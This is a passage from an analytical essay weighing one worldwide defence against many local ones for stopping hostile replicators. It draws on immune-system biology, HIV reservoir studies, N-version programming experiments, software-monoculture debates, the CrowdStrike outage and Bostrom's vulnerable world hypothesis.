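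T = a + c × V^(1/3) + b × M ÷ V²

where V is the volume of each node, M is body mass, and a, b and c are constants. The second term is the time to bring a sample to the node, which grows with the width of the region. The third is the time to recruit cells. It contains V² because a node twice as large needs half as many outside cells for each cell it already has, and also admits them twice as fast.

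T is smallest when the size of each node grows as M^(3/7) and the number of nodes as M^(4/7). Both delays then grow only as M^(1/7). The table applies this to a horse, starting from the roughly four hours that dendritic cells took in simulations of a mouse.

| Layout in the horse | Number of nodes, compared with a mouse | Size of each node | Time to bring a sample | Time to recruit cells |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
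| More nodes of the same size | 25,000 times | Same | 4 hours | 25,000 times as long |
| The same number of larger nodes | Same | 25,000 times | 5 days | No recruiting needed |
| More nodes and larger ones | 330 times | 77 times | 18 hours | 4 times as long |

The second layout is too slow, because the virus peaks within four days. The third roughly fits the little evidence on real nodes. Mice have 24 lymph nodes and horses about 8,000, or 333 times as many, almost exactly as the model predicts. Humans weigh about 3,000 times as much as mice, so they should have about 97 times as many nodes, each 31 times as large, but they have about 20 times as many, each 200 times as large. Wiegel and Perelson, whose earlier hypotheses the paper tested, had predicted that the number of nodes grows with the square root of body mass, which would give humans 55 times as many. It seems fairly safe to say that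 larger mammals have both more and larger nodes, but the exact rule is uncertain.

The claim that response time is constant is also approximate. Researchers measured the virus only once a day, so they could not tell whether a step took 4 hours or 18. Banerjee and Moses also found that the virus multiplies more slowly in larger animals, which would give a horse some extra time. But the starting values they chose for their fit assumed this, so their result does not independently confirm it.

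The best layout for a planetary defence depends on what has to travel. Banerjee and Moses applied their lymph node model to networks of robots and servers, and found that many small units work best if the servers can communicate with little overhead. This fits Vigilante, whose alerts reached almost every machine within seconds, after which each machine made its own filter. Freitas's defensive nanomachines, however, would have to travel physically. A depot holding 88 kilograms of them might be close to an outbreak but too small to stop it, and reinforcements from other depots would take time to arrive. Fewer, larger depots might therefore do better against some threats, but the model does not support a single central stockpile.

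Using shared reserves in one place can also weaken the defence elsewhere. *Atrophy of skin-draining lymph nodes predisposes for impaired immune responses* reports that a long-lasting worm infection in the guts of mice enlarged the lymph nodes there and shrank the ones that drain the skin. The mice then responded less well to a second infection. An attacker who can strike in two places might exploit the same weakness in a worldwide defence that moves its defenders to the first outbreak.

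### Restraint in the eye and brain

The biologist Peter Medawar found that foreign tissue grafts, which the body rejects in the skin, could survive in the front chamber of the eye. One of his colleagues later named this "immune privilege". *Evolution of the ocular immune system* recounts that the eye still rejected grafts that connected with the blood vessels of the iris. Grafts also survive unusually long in the brain.

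The most likely benefit of this restraint is that it protects cells the body can hardly replace. *Ocular Vascular Diseases* explains that neurons in the retina have little ability to renew or repair themselves, so inflammation that would heal in the skin could cause permanent blindness. But the restraint can also shield microbes from the rest of the immune system. According to *Ocular-cerebral immune dialogue*, it makes pathogens harder to clear from the brain.

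This is a good argument against giving every place the same defence, but a weak one for leaving places undefended. The eye and brain have strong physical barriers, and the defended body around them stops most invaders before they arrive. The body restrains its immune response in these tissues but still monitors them. *Meningeal lymphatic drainage* describes research showing that the back of the eye and the brain drain to the same lymph nodes in the neck. In mice, an immune response raised in the eye protected the brain against a herpes virus.

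### HIV's hidden reservoir

HIV resembles the undefended gap more closely. It infects T cells, which are part of the defence, and leaves a dormant copy of its genes in some long-lived ones. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from spreading to new cells but do not remove these copies. Between 100,000 and 10 million cells typically carry them. *The selected few* (Merad and Lichterfeld, 2026) reviews how such cells survive decades of treatment. After an early, faster decline, the intact copies have a half-life of about 4.5 years. At that rate, a 10,000-fold reduction would take 60 years.

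If a patient stops taking the drugs, the virus usually returns within weeks. Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting the outcomes of treatment to eradicate the latent reservoir for HIV-1*, calculated how small the reservoir would have to be to prevent this. They estimated that 57 cells a day leave the dormant state, that each has a 6.9% chance of restarting the infection, and that a cell stays in the reservoir for about 1,900 days on average. Without any reduction, about 7,600 cells would eventually restart the infection (57 × 0.069 × 1,900, allowing for rounding). If a treatment leaves a share q of the reservoir, then

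chance of a cure = e^(−7,600 × q)

| Reduction in the reservoir | Cells expected to restart the infection | Chance of a cure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100-fold | 76 | Practically zero |
| 1,000-fold | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.76 | 47% |
| 100,000-fold | 0.076 | 93% |

These results don't account for differences between patients. When Hill and colleagues included those differences, they found that curing 95% of patients would take about a 600,000-fold reduction.

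A few unusual patients fit this picture. Two people in Boston had transplants that reduced their reservoirs at least 1,000-fold, but the virus returned about three and eight months after they stopped treatment. A baby in Mississippi started treatment within 30 hours of birth and later went 27 months without drugs before the virus became detectable again. *Real-Time Predictions of Reservoir Size and Rebound Time* notes that the remnants in such cases can be too small for current tests to find.

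The size of the necessary reduction is uncertain. Pinkevych, Cromer and colleagues (2015), in *HIV Reactivation from Latency after Treatment Interruption*, looked at how soon the virus returned in 100 patients. They estimated that a cell restarts the infection once every six days, rather than four times a day. At that rate, a 50- to 70-fold reduction would delay the virus's return by about a year, and by Hill and colleagues' formula, a roughly 460-fold reduction would cure half of patients.

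Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2016), in *Insufficient Evidence for Rare Activation of Latent HIV*, replied that this analysis wrongly assumed the virus behaves identically in everyone. They also pointed out that reservoirs vary in size much more than the time the virus takes to return. If restarts were rare, someone with a tenth of the usual reservoir should wait about ten times as long for the first restart. This objection seems strong, so I put more weight on the larger reductions. Even on the optimistic estimate, a treatment that removed 99% of the reservoir would cure very few people.

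The immune system can sometimes suppress HIV without removing the reservoir. *Broadly neutralizing antibodies in adult males living with HIV* (Fumagalli, Kaczynska and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 68 men who had started treatment early in their infections and then stopped it. The virus returned within 20 weeks in 30 of the 34 men given a placebo, but in only 8 of the 34 given two long-lasting antibodies. According to the Los Angeles Times article *At San Francisco General, researchers are learning how to control HIV* (2026), seven of ten people in a smaller study with no control group controlled the virus for a time after a more elaborate series of immune treatments.

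Fisher, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Autologous neutralizing antibodies and polyfunctional T cells*, studied three people who suppressed HIV for years after receiving antibodies and stopping their drugs. All three still had HIV reservoirs of ordinary size. Two have gone more than 6.5 and 7.5 years without drugs. In the third, the virus returned after two and a half years, having accumulated mutations that let it escape both antibodies and T cells.

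HIV therefore supports the case for complete coverage if the aim is to remove the defence afterwards, because a tiny remnant is then enough to undo decades of work, as it would be for a disease close to eradication. But while a patient keeps taking effective drugs, millions of infected cells can remain without the infection spreading. The premise that a gap eventually overwhelms everything else is false for these patients, because the remnant cannot grow while the rest of the body is protected. This reasoning does not apply to a replicator that can multiply inside its gap.

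### Varied immune genes across a population

Animals of the same species also differ in ways that make them harder to attack. Each vertebrate inherits a few of the hundreds of versions of the genes that build MHC molecules, which display fragments of invaders to T cells. Schrom and colleagues explain that a mutation that hides a parasite in one host may make it easier to detect in the next.

Suppose people have ten equally common immune types, and a pathogen with an R of 3 has adapted to evade one of them. If everyone else resists it completely, R falls to 0.3 and the outbreak ends. If everyone has the vulnerable type, R stays at 3. Diversity here protects the population as a vaccine would, but nobody has to distribute it. If the other nine types prevent only half of infections, however, R is 1.65 and the disease still spreads, though more slowly.

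This supports having many different local defences, none of which needs to protect the whole population. Such diversity may be hard to copy on purpose. Schrom and colleagues note that users of uncommon operating systems already get some protection because attackers prefer larger groups of targets, but that cost and convenience push most people towards the same products.

### Where the comparison breaks down

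Almost all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and share its genes. If the body dies, they die too, so an infected cell usually gains nothing by surviving at the body's expense. Countries, however, have separate interests and can outlive each other. As in Barrett's example, the last country to eliminate a disease may lose by doing so, which creates a bargaining problem that doesn't arise between organs in the same body.

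Immune systems also evolved to meet a standard that people would reject. Natural selection favours whatever increases the number of offspring an animal leaves over its lifetime. Comfort and survival in old age have little effect on that number, which may be why immunity declines late in life and why bodies tolerate some chronic infections. An immune system can be good enough to preserve a species even in a century when half its members die of infection. After a disease kills half of a population, the survivors can restore its numbers in one generation if each pair raises four young.

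Today's immune systems also descend from those that did not fail, and countless animals with worse ones died. A planetary defence could not improve in this way, because there is only one planet. Drexler's sealed laboratories might replace some of the trial and error, and a defence could also learn during an attack, as a body does when its B cells compete and those that best match the invader multiply. But natural selection tunes immunity to past dangers. Schrom and colleagues describe experiments in which worms evolved burdensome defences in response to a deadly infection but not to a common, mild one. No animal's ancestors faced mirror bacteria or a designed nanomachine, so their survival is little evidence of how well a defence would work against either.

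We can still reasonably infer from biology that local detection and a shared response can work together without central control, because they do in every healthy vertebrate. This does not mean that such a defence would usually defeat a new kind of attacker, or that separate countries would cooperate as cells do.

Whether biology favours global coverage depends on whether the world is more like a body or a species. Stacey and Bar-Yam treated the internet as a body. They argued that protecting each computer separately is like having no police and leaving every household to guard itself. They proposed that security programs spread through the whole network by themselves while routers filter harmful traffic. The simulations in which 40 large networks contained Code Red support the filtering. Self-spreading security programs look much less attractive after Nachi, and Stacey and Bar-Yam acknowledged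 that such a system would also give attackers more opportunities.

A species has no shared immune system. Each animal defends itself, and many can die without the others losing anything they need to live. Countries facing influenza or measles are in much the same position, so separate defences can save the countries that have them. If the threat were mirror bacteria in the soil, or dust that blocks sunlight, countries would be more like organs in one body, where a liver that keeps out every germ still dies if the heart stops.

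## One system or many: single points of failure and overlap

People who prefer many local defences to one worldwide system could mean that each place should rely on its own defences, as each animal in a species does, or that several defences should protect each place, as they do each organ in a body. The first arrangement can make a disaster much more likely, while the second can make it much less likely.

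### Separate and overlapping defences

Suppose any one system has a 10% chance of missing an attack. If a single system guards the whole world, an attack gets through 10% of the time. That system is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone brings down the whole defence.

Suppose ten countries each have their own local defence, and each defence has an independent 90% chance of stopping an attack. If an attacker tries all ten, and a replicator that escapes in one country goes on to overwhelm the rest, the world is safe only if every defence works. The chance of that is 35% (0.9¹⁰), so the chance of disaster is 65%.

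Overlapping defences guard the same place, so a threat must get past all of them. If three defences each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, all three miss the same attack only 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

But overlapping systems may not fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once for the same reason, such as a shared design flaw. Let b be the share of each system's failures that have such a cause. If b is 10%, all three systems fail from a common cause 1% of the time. They all fail from unrelated causes another 0.07% of the time, for a total of about 1.1%.

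| Arrangement of n systems | Formula | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---:|
| One worldwide system | p | 10% |
| Ten separate defences, where one escape dooms all | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | 65% |
| Three overlapping defences that fail independently | pⁿ | 0.1% |
| Three overlapping defences with some common-cause failures | b × p + ((1 − b) × p)ⁿ | 1.1% |

Adding more overlapping systems would barely help in the last case. Even ten would miss 1% of attacks, because the common cause would defeat them all.

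The 65% figure assumes that one escape dooms everyone. If a failure harms only the country where it happens, ten separate defences lose one country per attack on average. A single worldwide system has the same average loss, because it has a one in ten chance of losing all ten countries. But the separate defences would lose all ten only once in ten billion attacks. They are therefore much better for human survival if countries can keep out each other's outbreaks, and much worse if they cannot.

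Countries can also combine the two arrangements. If ten countries each had three overlapping defences, and each country had a 1.1% chance of all three failing, the chance of this happening in at least one country would be about 10%, the same as with the single worldwide system. Overlap can therefore make up for the weakness of separate defences, provided the overlapping systems really differ.

### Programs that fail together

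Systems built by separate teams can still fail together. Some engineers assumed that failures would be independent when they used "N-version programming", in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran all 27 programs on the same million tests.

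The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than 0.1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of these. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Even programs written at different universities often failed on the same tests.

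The published counts also show how much overlap would have helped. The table gives the average number of tests, out of a million, on which all the programs in a randomly chosen group fail.

| Programs in the group | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

Three programs failed together about 7,000 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but only about 1/640 as often as one program failed by itself. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against trusting calculations that assume independence, but also evidence that overlap can be very useful. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is worthless.

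About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer that rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there. They warned that their result came from one small problem and might not apply to other problems. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

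Programs written by AI also tend to fail on the same tests. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. In the main experiment, two or more programs failed on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different programming languages often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to calculate the wrong kind of circle around three points.

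Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share was below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Countries that asked the same AI model to design their defences might therefore get separate systems with many of the same flaws.

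These experiments used random or fixed tests, but an attacker can choose which replicator to release. Someone who obtained copies of three overlapping defences could try a million variants against them in private and release only one that beat all three. A shared flaw that would almost never matter by chance could then be exploited in every attack. This is a good reason to make overlapping defences work in very different ways. For example, a replicator that stays cool enough to avoid detection by infrared satellites might still turn up in soil samples.

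Ordinary testing could not confirm that a set of defences is independent enough to protect the world. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. To show that three defences fail together less than once in a billion attacks, testers would need to observe billions of realistic attacks.

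### The dispute over software monocultures

A software monoculture is a network in which most machines run the same software. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had made the internet dangerously uniform. They distinguished random faults from cascade failures, in which each compromised machine attacks the next. Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against a cascade if they share the same flaw. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry or in government.

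They claimed that with this limit the risk of monoculture would no longer matter, which seems too strong. A worm that needs Windows could still infect half the machines. It would take about twice as long to double, because half its attempts would reach machines it could not use, but a worm as fast as Slammer would still finish spreading within minutes. The limit would help mainly because the other half would keep working, so it would reduce the damage much more than the chance of an outbreak.

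In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost. Airlines standardise their aircraft to save money on maintenance, even though a design defect could ground every aircraft of one type. This is a fair point about an ordinary business, but passengers of a grounded airline can fly with another. If a worldwide defence failed, there would be nothing to replace it.

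Bruce Schneier, one of the seven people who wrote the 2003 report, later found three flaws in its reasoning. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and protective software. This is partly why the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also requires more expertise, so one system secured by experts may be safer than two run by less skilled people. Finally, two or three kinds of system offer little protection compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato in South America, or the millions of genomes in a species.

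*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to run nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. It distinguishes three kinds of attack, and this distinction explains much of the disagreement. Attackers can exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, flaws in the software itself, or the trust between machines. A single configuration helps against the first kind because experts can check it carefully. Diversity helps against the second but can make the third easier. If all the machines trust each other, an attacker needs to break into only one, and a network with ten kinds of machine offers ten sets of flaws to choose from. Ten separate defences have the same problem if a single escape dooms everyone.

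Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but a computer automatically varies the details. For example, each machine can arrange its memory differently, so an attack written for one arrangement usually fails on the others. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would include a form of this (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Similarly, vertebrates share one design of immune system but inherit different MHC genes.

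Even with this compromise, an attack often crashes the program. That is much better than letting the attacker take control, but if the program is a defence, the crash could leave a gap in protection. Random changes to the details also don't correct a mistake in what the program is supposed to do, such as looking for the wrong kind of replicator.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the clearest recent example of a protective system failing in many places at once. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike updated its software for detecting attacks on Windows computers, to help it gather information about new threats. The update's data did not match what the program was built to handle, so the program tried to read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. A check that should have caught the problem missed it, and CrowdStrike had no specific test for it, according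 to SecurityWeek.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines. The outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and cut people off from banking and healthcare services, according to Insurance Journal (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

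The affected airlines, banks and hospitals had separate owners and had each chosen the software independently, but they failed together because they all received the same faulty update. Separate ownership therefore does little to prevent a common-cause failure when everyone buys the same product. If a hospital had kept spare computers for emergencies, those would have crashed too if they ran the same software and received the update.

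The outage is much weaker evidence against worldwide coverage. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), it affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were so large because many critical services used CrowdStrike. A worldwide defence that divided every computer equally among ten unrelated products would have lost a tenth of its coverage to a fault like this, while a national defence with one product could have lost all of it.

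CrowdStrike could probably have limited the damage by releasing the update in stages. If the update had first reached only 1% of the machines it eventually disabled, about 85,000 would have crashed. Updates of this type had not gone through the same tests as changes to the program itself, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, and CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where to install them. Releasing updates in stages is sensible when a threat spreads slowly, but against a worm that doubles every few seconds, even a ten-minute delay could make the update useless.

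### When the defence does the harm

No attacker caused the CrowdStrike outage. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* explains that security software can do this much damage because it has deeper access to a computer than an ordinary program. That access also makes it valuable to attackers. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers captured part of the defence, using a fake security update to get into tens of thousands of computers. A captured active shield could be far worse, because it would be designed to destroy things.

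Every extra system is also an extra chance of harm. If each has a 1% chance of doing serious damage, and these chances are independent, then

chance that at least one of n systems does harm = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

That is about 3% for three systems and nearly 10% for ten. With the common-cause failures in the earlier example, going from three overlapping systems to ten would lower the chance of a missed attack only from 1.1% to 1.0%, so the extra seven systems would mostly add danger.

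A defence can do harm even if nobody ever attacks. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of an attack that would be disastrous without a defence. A system that misses 10% of attacks lowers the risk of disaster to 0.1%. If the system also has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad disaster itself in that time, the total risk rises to 1.1%, so people would be slightly safer without it. A powerful defence is worth building only if the threat is likely enough, or if its builders can make the defence much safer than this.

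False alarms are probably the most common way for a defence to do harm. Suppose that a million depots of defensive nanomachines, like the ones Freitas proposed, each check once a day for dangerous replicators nearby. If each check has a one in a million chance of raising a false alarm, there will be about one false alarm a day worldwide. If a real outbreak happens once every ten years, there will be about 3,650 false alarms for each real one. Even if the depots never miss an outbreak, an alarm has only about a 0.03% chance of being real.

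These machines would have many opportunities to make mistakes, and Freitas listed possible false targets for those sweeping the air. A cubic metre of outdoor air can contain about a thousand fungal spores, a similar number of bacteria and, even in quiet countryside, 20 million dust particles. The nets would also encounter about 300 billion birds. Some birds would have replicators in their lungs, so the defenders would have to inspect or quarantine the birds without killing them.

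Requiring a second sensor to confirm each alarm would make false alarms much rarer. If the second sensor's mistakes were as rare as the first's and independent of them, the million depots would raise a false alarm about once in 2,700 years. But if one mistake in a thousand had a cause that triggered both sensors, such as an unusual dust storm, the depots would raise a false alarm about every three years.

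The same idea applies to whole systems. In the table, each system is assumed to miss 10% of attacks, have a 1% chance of acting harmfully, and make mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule for acting | Chance of missing an attack | Chance of harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| One system decides alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three may act | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 27% | 0.0001% |

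Requiring two of three systems to agree is better than relying on one system in both respects. This remains true if a tenth of the mistakes have a common cause, in which case the figures become 3.3% and 0.12%. The rule seems good for decisions such as opening a stockpile. But it prevents harm only if no system can act alone, and three swarms of armed nanomachines in the same forest might each act without the others' agreement. Reaching agreement also takes time, which matters most against the fastest replicators.

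Some systems have a safe default when their components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway controls in which two programs check each other and the signals turn red if their results differ. A defence against replicators has no such default, because doing nothing lets a real replicator grow, while acting on a false alarm may damage the place it guards.

### Whether defenders should copy themselves

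The danger from a defence also depends on whether its machines can reproduce. Freitas preferred stockpiled defenders that cannot copy themselves. He later suggested that it "should suffice" to combine worldwide surveillance with factories that could quickly make such defenders for a specific threat. The factories would not copy themselves either.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, quotes this proposal and agrees it would work in the early stages. But he expects hostile nanomachines to become more intelligent and varied, and thinks defensive ones will eventually have to multiply quickly and locally. In a talk the same year (Kurzweil, 2006), he argued that immune cells evolved to copy themselves for the same reason.

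Kurzweil was particularly worried about an attack in two phases. Replicators would first spread around the world over several weeks while using only one in every thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms, which would make them very hard to detect. They would then multiply everywhere at once and destroy the biosphere in about 50 doublings, or roughly 90 minutes. This estimate ignores the heat that Freitas expected to slow such rapid growth. Still, a factory in the nearest city might not respond in time, so the example supports placing defenders in advance, though it does not prove that the defenders must reproduce.

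Self-copying defenders would have the greatest advantage over a fixed stockpile when the threat is detected too late. Suppose 1,000 tonnes of defenders face 100,000 tonnes of attackers, which double every 1,000 seconds, and each defender needs 100 seconds to destroy an attacker its own size. Freitas's holding condition requires ten times as many defenders, so a fixed stockpile would lose.

If the defenders also doubled every 1,000 seconds, copying alone would leave the ratio of attackers to defenders unchanged. But each defender can destroy ten attackers in that time, so the ratio would start at 100 and fall by 10 in each doubling period, reaching zero after ten periods, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The attackers' total mass would peak at about 5.4 million tonnes, roughly 0.0001% of the mass of all living things. This calculation is only an illustration, because it ignores heat, shortages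 of materials and the time defenders need to find the last attackers, but it shows that Kurzweil had a good reason to want defenders that can multiply.

It also shows why people might fear self-copying defences. Once the last attacker was gone, about a million tonnes of defenders would remain, built from materials taken from the environment, and all of them would have to stop copying themselves. The vaccine-derived polio outbreaks and the Nachi worm are much milder examples of such defences causing problems of their own.

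Kurzweil reports that Bill Joy, a computer scientist known for warning about self-replicating technologies, feared that a nanotechnological immune system might attack the world it was supposed to protect, as the body's immune system does in an autoimmune disease. Kurzweil replied that nobody would give up their immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, since most people would die within weeks without one.

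I don't find this reply very convincing. People need their immune systems because germs are already everywhere, whereas nobody has yet built a dangerous nanomachine. An autoimmune disease harms one person at a time, but if all the defenders on Earth had the same flaw, they might harm everyone at once. Joy's warning is therefore a strong reason not to release a self-copying defence before it is needed, though such a defence might still be the best option if hostile replicators were already spreading.

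Kurzweil discusses Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a way to control self-copying machines. Each machine would have to get its copying instructions from a secure server, so its owners could stop it from multiplying by switching off the server. This would be useful for defenders, but the server would be a single point of failure. An attacker who blocked its signal could stop the defence from growing, and one who captured it might be able to control the defensive machines. Kurzweil also warns that a determined person could redesign the machines to keep their instructions and pass them on.

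In *The Superswarm Option*, the novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) argued that no command centre should exist, because an enemy could destroy it or take it over. He imagined a swarm of self-copying defenders in every place that a hostile nanomachine could reach, including the oceans and deep underground. Each would constantly signal that all was well. If the signals in some area weakened or stopped, the neighbouring defenders would attack from every side and multiply until they had won. If part of the swarm malfunctioned, the healthy parts would attack it.

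This arrangement would remove one single point of failure, but it would not protect against a mistake shared by every defender. Healthy defenders can remove faulty ones only if most of the swarm is healthy and can recognise the fault. The alarm would also go off whenever signals stopped, whatever the cause. If a solar storm interrupted the signals over a continent, the swarm might begin multiplying there even though no threat was present.

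Marlow thought false alarms would do limited damage because the defending superswarm would attack only hostile nanomachines. But it would also take apart other materials to build more of itself. He relied on a list of priorities to keep it from consuming people and wildlife, and admitted that if the superswarm went wrong on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it". He called the plan insane and did not recommend it, though he thought having no such defence was probably more insane.

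Freitas's approach seems the better starting point, because a mistake with a fixed stockpile can do no more damage than the machines already in it can cause. The approach would need very good surveillance, since the stockpile cannot grow to catch up if the warning comes too late. Kurzweil may be right that a fixed stockpile would eventually be inadequate. Even then, defenders that can make only a fixed number of copies would be much safer than a swarm that can grow without limit.

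## Who would run a worldwide defence

Even defenders that cannot copy themselves need somebody to decide when to release them. If there are depots all over the world, it is tempting to conclude that a single world authority must decide. That conclusion usually rests on three claims:

1. Against some replicators, a defence has to work everywhere.
2. Some countries will refuse to take part, or will do their part badly.
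3. Only an authority above those countries can make up for this.

The first claim may be true of mirror bacteria, but it is false of measles unless the aim is eradication. The second is nearly always true, because a few of the world's 200 or so countries will fail at almost any task. The third is the weakest, because worldwide reach requires a world authority only if nobody can persuade, pay or work around the countries that refuse. Infrared satellites can scan a country for hot spots even if its government objects. WHO led the campaign to eradicate smallpox without the power to compel any government, and richer countries paid part of the cost.

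### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the best-known argument that persuasion might not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white balls, which do good, or grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black ones so far only by luck.

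Nuclear weapons are his main example of that luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, governments could hardly have kept the method secret or kept people from getting the ingredients.

Bostrom says that the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

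- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of all people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

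A black ball could be a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, or an experiment with a hidden danger. The kind most relevant to replicators is a technology that makes mass destruction easy. A nuclear bomb destroys one city, so hundreds of people would have to use one before civilisation fell, but a pathogen spreads by itself. Bostrom imagines one that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. He expects civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

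He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause such destruction whatever the punishment. The table assumes exactly one in a million, each making one attempt that succeeds unless the police stop it.

| People able to make the pathogen | Expected number of attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Share of attempts police must stop for a 90% chance of safety |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
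| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 89% |
| 10 million | 10 | Practically 100% | 98.9% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | Practically 100% | 99.999% |

No police force has ever come close to the figure in the last row. But the table also shows how much safer the world would be if few people had the ability. Bostrom recommends steps in this direction, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored firms instead of letting anyone buy a machine. He regards these as partial and perhaps temporary remedies, because they would not help against a weapon made from common materials.

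### Why Bostrom turns to surveillance and world governance

Bostrom reaches his remedy by ruling out the alternatives, as Drexler did with active shields. Stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Censorship fails because somebody else will rediscover the secret. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

Changing people's motives would also have a limited effect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk of this kind of devastation by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill somewhere between a million people and everyone on Earth, and that each tenfold range is equally likely. There are nearly four such ranges. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if there were fewer than twice as many as it takes to destroy it. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold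 range, so halving prevents the destruction in roughly 8% of cases (0.3 ÷ 3.9).

Bostrom calls the first of the two remaining options preventive policing. To show how far this could go, he describes a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems flag suspicious recordings for an officer, who reviews them and can send a drone or the police. If this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's output. He expects that, after a few cities had been destroyed, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

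The second option is global governance. If one release can kill billions, everyone's safety depends on the state that does the least to prevent it. A single state that declines to watch its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, puts everyone else at risk. Surveillance of individuals also does not stop governments that want to use the weapon themselves.

This argument supports having a reliable way to overrule states that refuse, which doesn't require a world government. Bostrom says powerful multilateral institutions could provide it, or one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency. The argument also assumes that nothing can protect people after the release. But Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when people can affordably keep the damage to an acceptable level. A country whose buildings, vaccines and hospitals could keep R below 1 for any new pathogen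 would have much less reason to care how other countries police their citizens. So the case for a world authority is strongest for threats that nobody can defend against locally, such as a mirror bacterium that ruins soils and forests.

### What Bostrom concedes, and what his critics add

Bostrom takes no position on whether the world should build such a system. He discusses the drawbacks only briefly because he considers them well known. Better surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology took control of it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

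He also rejects the compromise of waiting until a black ball appears, because building the surveillance would take many years and the warning might last only hours or days. States could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which anyone who seized control of the system could switch on. To reduce this danger, he suggests that the system should work only with the permission of several independent parties.

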